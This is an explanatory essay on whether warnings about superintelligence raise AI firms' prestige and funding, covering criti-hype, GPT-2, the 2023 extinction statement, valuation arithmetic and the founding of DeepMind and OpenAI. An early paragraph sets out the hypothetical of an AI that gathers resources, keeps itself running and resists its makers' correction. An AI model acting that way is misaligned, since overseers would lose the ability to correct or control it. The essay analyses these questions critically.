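# Do warnings about superintelligence raise AI firms' prestige and funding?

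## What is the charge that warnings about superintelligence are advertising?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". Several frontier AI firms, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now name it as a goal.

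Some people think that building superintelligence could kill everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, much as King Midas did when his food turned to gold. Whatever a system's goal, staying switched on and gathering resources will help it succeed. A system able to improve itself might quickly pass human ability, as the mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965. If its makers see that it is pursuing the wrong goal and try to correct it, it will have a reason to resist, and if it is superintelligent by then, it will probably win. Every step is disputed, but the argument only works if the machine is extraordinarily powerful, so anyone who explains this danger also describes a remarkable product.

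Some of the people who warn about superintelligence also sell AI. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. All three have publicly backed the claim that AI carries a risk of human extinction, and they continue to build it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

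Critics explain this odd combination by saying that the warnings are advertisements. Naureckas (2026) jokes in *The AI Mythos* that a firm that can destroy the world ought to be able to do wonders for your hedge fund. He was responding to Anthropic's decision to keep a model called Claude Mythos from the general public. He quotes Brian Phillips of the Ringer, who points out that carmakers don't usually frighten people about their new trucks, and that the AI industry had previously called products too dangerous to release.

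### The GPT-2 release

The best-known earlier case dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word), but declined to publish the full version. It said people might use the model to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a much smaller version, then larger ones at intervals, and finally the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Well before then, newspapers had described the model as too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work.

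The episode is weaker evidence about superintelligence than its fame suggests, because OpenAI was worried about forgery and spam, which don't require a machine smarter than a person. OpenAI also had no commercial language model on sale in early 2019, so if the announcement worked as an advertisement, it worked on investors, recruits and reporters. Critics saw a pattern in which a firm withholds a model, explains the danger, gets headlines about the model's power, and releases it later without visible disaster. The events fit that pattern, but they also fit OpenAI's explanation that it was trying out a practice laboratories would need once their models became seriously dangerous.

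### Criti-hype, and how the word moved

Two years later, in the February 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word critics now use for this sort of thing, "criti-hype", though he had other people in mind. He meant criticism that draws on the hype around a technology and adds to it. Promoters say an invention will transform society, and the critic agrees but calls the transformation terrible instead of wonderful. Nobody checks whether the invention does what its promoters claim.

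One of Vinsel's examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media. In it, Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, warned that designers' decisions would give two billion people thoughts they didn't intend to have. Vinsel objected that Harris had no evidence that designers can do this on purpose. Another example was Shoshana Zuboff, who argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that the big platforms have a formidable power to predict and steer behaviour. The platforms' sales staff had been telling advertisers much the same, so Zuboff was repeating a sales claim even though it horrified her.

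Vinsel was complaining about scholars, film-makers and activists, and his target has not changed. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he criticises academics who publicly deplore technology's harms but choose to study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. Others have kept his meaning too. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies it to emotion AI, software whose makers say it can detect feelings. It argues that campaigners who concentrate on the more dramatic uses, such as the surveillance of protests, leave job applicants unprotected and reinforce the makers' claim that the software can read emotions.

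The word spread quickly in AI during 2023. In February, LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended the essay on Twitter as an account of work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers. So a senior figure at an AI company, who was himself a critic of the people who warned, helped bring the term into the argument about AI.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They noted that the letter relied on OpenAI's own GPT-4 paper for the claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and argued that tests written for humans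 reveal little about a model's usefulness in the real world. The letter therefore criticized OpenAI for carelessness while repeating its boast, which made it criti-hype in Vinsel's sense. But repeating a firm's claim is hype only if the claim is inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor had a fair case in 2023. By April 2026, however, Axios was describing Mythos as able to crack critical vulnerabilities in the operating systems and browsers that most people use, and a critic who repeats that may be accurately reporting what the system can do.

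Writers stretched the idea further when they applied it to the firms themselves. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that spring, Nirit Weiss-Blatt borrowed from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had argued that alarm about disinformation on Facebook supported the company's pitch to advertisers, who would love a machine that can persuade anybody. The same reasoning covers OpenAI, with investors and future employees in place of advertisers and superintelligence in place of persuasion. Weiss-Blatt called Altman's warnings part of a "marketing strategy" and cited Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times*, who thought universal doomsaying was just what OpenAI wanted.

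Weiss-Blatt's main evidence is weaker than it looks. Altman had written that a successful transition to a world with superintelligence was "perhaps the most important – and hopeful, and scary – project in human history". Weiss-Blatt presents this as a description of OpenAI's products and omits the word "hopeful". Still, the view that such warnings are advertising caught on. When Vinsel was a guest on Vice's podcast *Cyber*, the show introduced his term with the remark that technology could ruin us all, or so people say "when they're selling something".

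Vinsel accused critics of gullibly accepting other people's claims. The charge against executives is different, because an executive who warns about his own product hasn't borrowed the claim from anyone. If the warning is hype, he is either deceiving people or profiting from a sincere fear, and the term "criti-hype" doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They included Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers.

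None of the three chief executives had signed the request for a pause two months earlier. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) concluded from this that the new one-sentence statement "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" and leaves its leaders free to do as they like. Popular Science's headline suggested that the warning might be more of the same hype, and the magazine noted that critics pointed instead to harms AI was already doing, such as profiting from exploited labour and stolen data. But Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Fortune that the statement was short because long ones bury their message and people find small details to object to.

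Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not, and neither did Sundar Pichai of Google or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Nadella told *Wired* the following month that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, and talked instead about something bigger than the industrial revolution. If talk of extinction sells AI, the chief executives of some of the companies with the most AI to sell passed up free advertising. Defenders of the charge can reply that Microsoft already had customers and a reputation to protect, while a younger firm had to persuade investors that its research would matter at all. That seems possible, but it is narrower than the theory critics usually state, because it makes the value of a warning depend on who gives it.

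Fortune's point about how little the one-sentence statement required of its signers has held up better. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another letter, which asked governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is demonstrably controllable and the public approves. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development* records that the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign it. Executives signed the statement that asked nothing of them but not the requests that would have stopped their work. That behavior is consistent with using warnings as advertising, but also with being frightened of AI and believing that a less careful rival would carry on regardless.

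### What the critics are claiming

"It's just marketing" can mean at least three things. Each needs different evidence, and people arguing about them tend to switch between them.

The charge can mean that firms warn in order to sell. Direct evidence of that motive would be internal plans, or conduct that makes no sense for a person who believes the warning. Weiss-Blatt offers neither, only a series of alarming quotations and a plausible beneficiary. Before ChatGPT had competitors, critics had already made the same accusation against Elon Musk, who warned about AI while developing it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, reply that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him, so the conspiracy "falls flat". But this shows only that the gift came before the accusation, not that it came before the motive. Weiss-Blatt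 mentions the same $10 million, which went to the Future of Life Institute, and takes it as a sign of whose agenda the institute serves.

The charge can also mean that warnings help firms whatever the speaker intends. Even a terrified person's warning can be a capability signal, a statement from which listeners infer that a product is powerful. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) gives the fullest list of supposed benefits. In its account, talk of extinction makes the technology sound sophisticated and the work sound important, which helps with publicity and hiring. Such talk also encourages investment by feeding a race for the most powerful systems. It gives company executives a leading voice on regulation, and the resulting rules may burden smaller competitors more than large ones. The paper presents these benefits as fact, although it earlier lists whether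 AI companies benefit from such talk among the questions on which people disagree. It measures none of the benefits, and much of the list rests on opinion pieces.

Swoboda and colleagues looked at the investment part of the charge and found no evidence of cause and effect. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, did rise nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the sudden progress then frightened people. They add that deliberately spreading fear would be a considerable risk for a firm, because worried voters and politicians may ask for more regulation. One of the group works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. Their argument also rests on plausibility. Funding could have risen this much without fear, but fear may still have raised some of the money.

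The remaining claim is that critics outside the firms also help them. It is closest to what Vinsel wrote, and it should trouble campaigners most. Bristow and colleagues say that well-meaning academics and charities can promote corporate interests without intending to. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* likewise allows that those who warn may have reached their views "in good faith" while others exploit them. The claim about outside critics does not follow from the claim about executives. Listeners might hear a boast when a chief executive calls his product deadly and a reason to stay away when Hinton does. The reverse is also possible, since they may discount an interested party and believe a scientist who gave up his job.

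The advertising charge is separate from the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Sarah Myers West made that complaint about the pause letter in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, where she said that hypothetical risks draw attention away from enforcement needed now. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes the same case, citing wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. Warnings could distract the public and its officials even if no firm gained money or recruits from them. But the evidence that they do is thin. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

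### Prestige and stigma

Prestige is standing that makes investors, staff, customers and officials want to be associated with a firm. Stigma is a shared judgement that discredits a firm or a whole industry and makes others avoid the association. A firm can have both at once with different audiences. For example, a fund manager may want its shares while a graduate's friends disapprove of her working there.

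Some opponents of superintelligence hope that stigma will hold back its development, which regulation so far has not done. If building it became shameful, good engineers might go elsewhere and politicians might stop posing with the founders. The obvious way to create that stigma is a danger framing, a message whose main point is that the technology could cause catastrophe. But if outside warnings raise the firms' prestige, a campaign built on that message helps the firms, however honest the campaigners are. If executives only hope that fear will sell, and are wrong, campaigners lose nothing by agreeing with them about the danger. So proof of a cynical motive at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't settle what campaigners should say. That depends on how investors, recruits and voters respond to the warnings, and whether they respond differently to a misconduct framing, a message whose main point is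 that a firm acted recklessly, broke its word or deceived people.

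## How could warning that a product may kill everyone make its maker more valuable?

A warning can affect a firm's valuation by changing what investors believe about the technology, or by influencing customers, recruits, legislators or the press. Bristow and colleagues describe most of these routes in only a line each, which is too little to show when one would work or fail.

### Danger as a sign of power

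Critics most often argue that such a warning signals capability. In their view, an investor who hears that a machine might kill everyone concludes that it must be remarkable. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigns for open-source AI, says in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that a few entrepreneurs have attracted investors this way, but he names none. In Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo extended the argument to customers, though he believed that most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere. He argued that people who think AI is that powerful worry about falling behind if their business, agency or classroom does without it.

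Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the amount by which a warning should change an investor's mind. He starts with some odds that the firm's technology is powerful. He then multiplies them by the chance that a capable firm would issue the warning, divided by the chance that a weak firm would:

new odds = old odds × P(warning if capable) ÷ P(warning if weak)

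Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor gives the firm a 10% chance of having powerful technology, or odds of 1 to 9. He thinks 80% of capable firms would warn and 50% of weak ones would. The warning then multiplies the odds by 1.6 (80/50), raising the chance to about 15%. But if weak firms are just as likely to warn as capable ones, the multiplier is 1 and the chance stays at 10%, however frightening the warning is.

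A warning costs almost nothing to issue. If warnings attract money, weak firms will copy them, and the multiplier will fall towards 1. A sensible investor would therefore look for evidence that a weak firm couldn't imitate or wouldn't pay for. Anthropic provided results along with its warning about Claude Mythos, the model it kept from general release. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times) that the model found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. A weak firm that falsely claimed such findings would have no flaws to show the software's makers. Once somebody has checked the flaws, they are strong evidence of ability, and the warning adds little.

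In the example, a capable firm stays silent 20% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, so silence lowers the chance that a firm is capable from 10% to about 4%. Averaged over all firms, the investor's estimate is still 10%. Warnings that firms give about their own products can therefore move money from silent firms to those that warn, but they can't make the average firm look better to investors who reason correctly. Critics who think that talk of doom inflates the whole industry's value have to assume that investors reason badly. If investors reason well, warnings can raise that value only by containing real information about the technology, and the increase isn't inflation.

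A general warning about superintelligence also leaves open who will build it. An investor who finds Altman's fears convincing could buy shares in Google, or in a company that makes chips for everyone. Dangerous things aren't always profitable, either. A new pathogen could kill millions and have no commercial value. Danger implies value only if customers will pay for the ability that makes a system dangerous. That is at least plausible for superintelligence, because a machine that could outwit its makers could presumably also write their software and run their businesses.

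### Trust won by admitting a weakness

Olson has another explanation of why warnings might help sell AI. She says studies going back to the 1940s show that an argument is more persuasive when the speaker acknowledges its weaknesses, especially with educated or sceptical audiences. An executive who tells the Senate that AI could go badly wrong sounds honest, so people may believe the rest of what he says.

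The early work comes from the psychologists Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, who ran experiments on soldiers during the Second World War. Some soldiers received a one-sided argument, and others received one that reached the same conclusion but included opposing points. The textbook chapter *The Communication* reports two groups of 214 soldiers and a control group of 197. The psychologists' own account, which the Social Science Research Council has put online, adds that they compared soldiers by initial opinion and intellectual ability. The idea that candour works best on educated or sceptical people presumably comes from this comparison.

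Later research gives that idea little support. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many such experiments and found that education and initial opinion made no substantial difference. It mattered much more whether the speaker answered the objection. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection and answered it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raised an objection without answering it were less persuasive. Advertisements that admitted a drawback without answering it were more credible than one-sided advertisements but no more persuasive.

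O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, revisited this body of work, which covers 107 studies and 20,111 people. The average correlation between including the other side and persuading the audience was −0.002, which is effectively zero. They also estimated that the next such study's result would probably fall between −0.28 and 0.27. An admission might therefore noticeably help or hurt a speaker, who can't predict which from the average.

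Olson notes that AI executives' warnings now come with solutions. Anthropic announced Mythos together with Project Glasswing, a partnership with technology firms to protect software from it. In April 2026, OpenAI published 13 pages of proposals for dealing with lost jobs, including a public wealth fund and a four-day week. This is close to the approach that worked in O'Keefe's results, which is to raise an objection and answer it. The approach helped in messages other than advertisements, but the few studies of advertisements found no significant benefit, so the prediction for AI firms depends on whether listeners think they are hearing an advertisement. Admitting that a product may kill the customer is also very different from admitting an ordinary drawback.

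Candour and the capability signal also weaken each other. Admitting a weakness earns trust because the speaker seems to be giving something up. If the listener takes "our model may be too powerful" as a boast, the speaker no longer seems to be giving anything up, so the warning earns no extra trust.

### The appeal of a warning label

Perhaps danger attracts people. The psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested this in 1996 by comparing two theories about warning labels on violent television. The "forbidden fruit" theory is that people see the label as a threat to their freedom, resent it, and want to watch the program more, a response psychologists call reactance. The "tainted fruit" theory is that people learn from the label that the program may harm them and want to watch it less.

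Bushman and Stack gave 360 college students, half of them men and half women, one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films, according to Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof's *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (2012). They printed the warnings in capital letters between asterisks so that nobody would miss them. Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises the results of three experiments. In the first, warning labels increased interest in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. In the second, the labels had a particularly strong effect on people who agreed with statements such as "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite". In the third, a notice that a film contained some violence made violent programmes more interesting when it also advised viewers to use their discretion, so the attraction came at least partly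 from the instruction.

That makes the result hard to apply to superintelligence. A chief executive who says that AI might cause extinction isn't telling anybody to stop using it, so there is no instruction to resent. Keeping a model from the public is a closer match. Gosselt and colleagues mention a related idea, commodity theory, which predicts that people value a thing more when they can't get it or can get it only with effort. Access to GPT-2 in 2019 and Mythos in 2026 was restricted in this way.

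People also don't always choose what they want. In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) offered 360 students a choice of cream cheeses. One group saw how much of each cheese's energy came from fat, another saw the same figure with a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and the rest saw no label. The students who read the warning wanted to taste the full-fat cheese about as much as those who saw no label, but when they had to pick one to eat, they picked leaner cheeses. Bushman's explanation is that people can tell themselves violent television affects only others, but they know fat can clog their own arteries. If he is right, a warning puts people off once they believe the danger is real and applies to them.

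Someone warned that a cheese is bad for his heart can protect himself by choosing a different cheese. Someone who believes that superintelligence may kill everyone also faces a personal danger, but cancelling his ChatGPT subscription makes no noticeable difference to his chance of dying from it, so he has little selfish reason to cancel.

Gosselt and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had found a forbidden-fruit effect because they gave people a conspicuous label and hardly any information about the product. They showed 657 schoolchildren, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the covers of real DVDs and games, with any Dutch age ratings and warning symbols in their normal size and position. On a ten-point scale, the children gave 6.00 to products with no age rating, 6.02 to products they were old enough for, and 6.01 to products they were too young for. The younger children liked products with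 warning symbols slightly less than products without them. A 1992 American study that used real album covers had also found that warnings reduced the albums' appeal.

A label seems to matter most when people know little else about the product. An investor reading about GPT-2 in February 2019 couldn't try the full model and had few other facts to go on. A company that uses a model every day and measures the results has more information, like a child who can see the whole DVD cover, so the maker's warnings should affect it less.

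### Selling the defence

A frightening product can create demand for protection from it. Altman has likened this pitch to selling bomb shelters. Olson reports that Anthropic let only a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, use Mythos. A company that believes Mythos can break into its software has reason to want early access, so that it can find and fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. Ng describes another form of the pitch, in which a firm calls its competitors' products dangerous and its own safe. He adds that new safety laws would create customers for businesses that help AI developers comply, and he accuses a prominent backer of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, of that kind of conflict of interest.

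All this depends on customers being able to buy protection for themselves. A bank can pay to repair its own software and become safer than the bank next door. But if a firm makes superintelligence safe, it also protects people who paid nothing, so every customer would prefer somebody else to pay. A firm may therefore sell security services by warning about hacking, but it needs a government or a donor to pay for protection from extinction. Even the bank may choose a supplier that didn't create the danger if it offers the same protection.

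### Careful people must build it first

Governments and donors are also the natural audience for the argument that careful people had better build superintelligence first, because someone will build it anyway. The worse it would be for a careless firm to win, the more valuable a careful firm looks, and the stronger the reason to fund it. Calo describes a national version of this argument, in which American policymakers conclude that they mustn't let China win by investing too little or regulating too much. The argument can also make a well-paid job at an AI company seem to a worried engineer not just important but a duty.

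A warning can make a firm more valuable only if listeners who fear the technology also believe that nobody can stop the race, that this firm is more careful than its rivals, and that building superintelligence first would let it prevent the disaster rather than cause it sooner. If governments could enforce a ban, nobody would need a careful winner. And when several firms all claim to be the careful one, each gives the others a reason to hurry. Evidence that a firm had broken its promises would undermine this argument more directly than further evidence that the technology is deadly, which would leave the argument intact.

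### Helpful rules and free publicity

Frightened legislators may pass laws that protect the firms already in the market. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including developers who publish their models for anyone to use. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a firm with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. The start-up closes or sells itself, leaving the large firm with one fewer competitor. Bristow and colleagues add that a firm can look responsible by asking for rules about extinction while it escapes rules about the systems it already sells, such as those on privacy or the use of people's data.

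But the advantage disappears if the law exempts small developers, or if the cost of complying rises with the size of the model. Firms also can't control what frightened legislators will do. Calo points out that Altman signed the extinction statement and also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if regulation became too burdensome. Both actions make sense for a firm that wants some rules and not others, but a legislature that took the extinction statement literally might reasonably want the rules the firm opposes.

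Publicity carries less political risk. Ng calls fear an inexpensive way to get people talking about a company. Bristow and colleagues say newspapers cooperate because dramatic stories bring in readers, and because readers tend to think pessimists are clever and optimists are naive. This can happen without anyone planning it. Ng says he has watched people make a mild remark about the dangers of AI, enjoy the attention, and say something stronger next time. Later they may feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. Ng also admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

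Publicity helps a firm most when few people have heard of it, and only helps if some of the people it reaches go on to invest, apply for jobs or become customers. Its effect also fades. In April 2026, Olson described existential risk as a passé subject for AI executives, who had turned to job losses and cyberattacks. They may have been following the headlines, or may have started talking about nearer dangers because those had become real.

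### What a warning does to the price

An investor can fully believe a firm's warning and still pay more for the firm because of it. Suppose a firm is worth $5,000 billion if its technology proves transformative and $200 billion if it doesn't. Investors initially think the chance of transformative technology is 10%. The firm's warning then convinces them that the chance is 15%, but also that transformative technology would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, which would leave them with nothing. In the last row of the table, the warning also leads the state to take a quarter of the payoff from transformative technology.

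| Situation | Calculation ($ billion) | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10% × 5,000 + 90% × 200 | 680 |
| Warning | 15% × 80% × 5,000 + 85% × 200 | 770 |
| Warning, and the state takes a quarter | 15% × 80% × 3,750 + 85% × 200 | 620 |

The warning adds $90 billion to the firm's value, even though the firm's product may kill its shareholders. The gain comes entirely from investors' higher opinion of the technology. If they had believed in the danger but kept their estimate of the technology's chances at 10%, the firm's value would have dropped to $580 billion. That estimate has to rise to nearly 13% for the firm to regain its original value, so the valuation depends heavily on whether the warning convinces investors that the technology is more capable than they had thought.

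The state's share then more than cancels the gain. It costs investors $150 billion, which happens to be what the risk of extinction costs them. Before the state takes anything, an investor who thinks only about his average return would be indifferent between a 20% risk of extinction and a 20% tax on the transformative payoff.

Everyone else would see a difference. In the example, the overall chance of extinction is 3%, which means 240 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. That risk lowers the firm's market value by $150 billion, or $625 per expected death, and only because dead shareholders can't collect their profits. An investor can't lose more than his stake, and nobody charges him for the risk to people who have no stake in the firm, so their deaths don't affect the price.

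Even $625 may be too high. If everyone dies, government bonds will be as worthless as AI shares, so an investor choosing between the two can leave extinction out of the comparison. Refusing to buy the shares wouldn't make him any safer if someone else would buy them instead.

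## Did fear of superintelligence help to found, fund and staff the AI firms?

The investor in that example wants a profit and ignores everyone else's deaths, but several of the people who funded the first frontier AI firms said they did so because they were afraid of superintelligence and wanted some say over who built it.

### DeepMind's first investors

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning about superintelligence for more than twenty years. He helped to found the Singularity Institute, a small Californian charity that studied the danger, and the investor Peter Thiel was one of its main donors. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for money for DeepMind, the London start-up they were founding with Mustafa Suleyman, and both spoke at the institute's annual conference. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house, and that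 Thiel's venture capital firm later invested £1.4 million. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that Yudkowsky played a role in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

The introduction is therefore fairly well documented, but it is much less clear that fear made Thiel invest. Hassabis has said that he got Thiel's attention by talking about chess. The institute may have helped mainly by bringing together the few people who took human-level machines seriously, including Thiel, who had money to invest. If Thiel ever had the fear, he didn't keep it. Gizmodo quotes a lecture from September 2025 in which he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". An investor can believe what Yudkowsky says about the power of future machines and still ignore his warning.

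Elon Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might become dangerous, and not to make money. His biographer Walter Isaacson puts the investment at $5 million. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also worries that AI could cause human extinction, held about 1% of the company through his fund. Both investments were small compared with what Google paid for DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly between $400 million and $650 million, and nobody has suggested that Google bought it out of fear.

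### Altman, Musk and the founding of OpenAI

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and in a second post he called for government regulation. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei; Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute Yudkowsky had helped to found. At the time, Altman was president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had no AI model to sell.

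Three months later Altman wrote to Musk. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on the forum LessWrong of emails that came out through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought that humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that in that case it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, owned by a nonprofit, with pay like a start-up's. His argument that careful people must build AI first persuaded Musk.

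Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding purpose as a charity. It went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and on 18 May the jury found that he had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits. The judge adopted their advisory verdict the same day, and Musk promised to appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The trial produced many documents about why people founded OpenAI, but it did not determine which founders were sincere.

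Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all". Fortune (2026) reports that he traced the whole story of OpenAI to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page. Page had called him a "specieist", meaning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that Musk put humanity's survival above AI's. Musk also argued that the only way to prevent AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is a for-profit.

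Musk needed the jury to believe in his charitable motives, so his testimony is weak evidence of them. His emails from 2015 are better evidence because he wrote them before the lawsuit. That November, he told Altman he would give the new laboratory as much time as was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. If he really thought AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "action should follow belief". The exchange appears in Field's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

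Altman's emails are harder to judge. He was asking a billionaire who feared AI for money, so his remarks about safety were part of a pitch for funding. He had already said similar things publicly on his blog. But in June 2015 he also suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, then releasing it with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was at least thinking about how a warning would look, although the rules he had in mind would presumably have applied to his own laboratory too.

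Much of the fear in these emails is about Google rather than a machine that escapes everyone's control. Musk wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind, which he thought was seeking one ring to rule them all. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that they worried he might become the dictator. Fear of who will control superintelligence is much more useful to someone starting a company than fear of superintelligence whoever owns it, because a person who is afraid that Google will own it can respond by funding a competitor.

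### Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Eliezer Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone would discuss the subject, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the tweet. People who think warnings help the firms often cite it because the main beneficiary seems to be admitting that they do.

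Altman was probably also teasing. Yudkowsky had spent years saying that people like Altman would get everyone killed, and Smoking Robot reads the tweet as Altman retaliating. Altman wrote it more than seven years after the events. He had no part in DeepMind's first funding round, so he knew about that only secondhand. He does know why he helped to start OpenAI. None of the 2015 emails in the LessWrong collection mentions Yudkowsky, but Muehlhauser's help with the blog posts shows that Altman was talking to Yudkowsky's colleagues that spring. The tweet is good evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas influenced Altman. Its claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI is much harder to believe, because so many people were designing the chips and algorithms.

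### What the donors promised and what they gave

In October 2015 Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk. The following month Musk told Brockman that they needed to announce a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed $1 billion and said he would cover whatever others didn't provide. In December OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments.

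Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017 (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, 2026). In 2023 he had claimed to have given $100 million. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him about the difference, he replied that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and that "without me, it would not exist" (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). Altman testified that he had donated more than $20 million himself (KTVU, *Live updates*).

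The other large donor with a stated fear of AI was Open Philanthropy, which gives away money mainly for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership, which would let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety, than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI.

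OpenAI has said that its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk and Open Philanthropy together supplied about half of the total. This is a strong link between fear and funding, and probably the best documented one. But the donations totaled only about an eighth of the announced $1 billion. That figure was partly an advertisement, and it promoted OpenAI's financial backing rather than the danger of AI.

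### When donations were not enough

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, then increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. That September, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis summarised the founders' estimates of what donors might give. Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions of dollars, but Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. She added that the idea of a for-profit had annoyed Karnofsky, who had potentially offered more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

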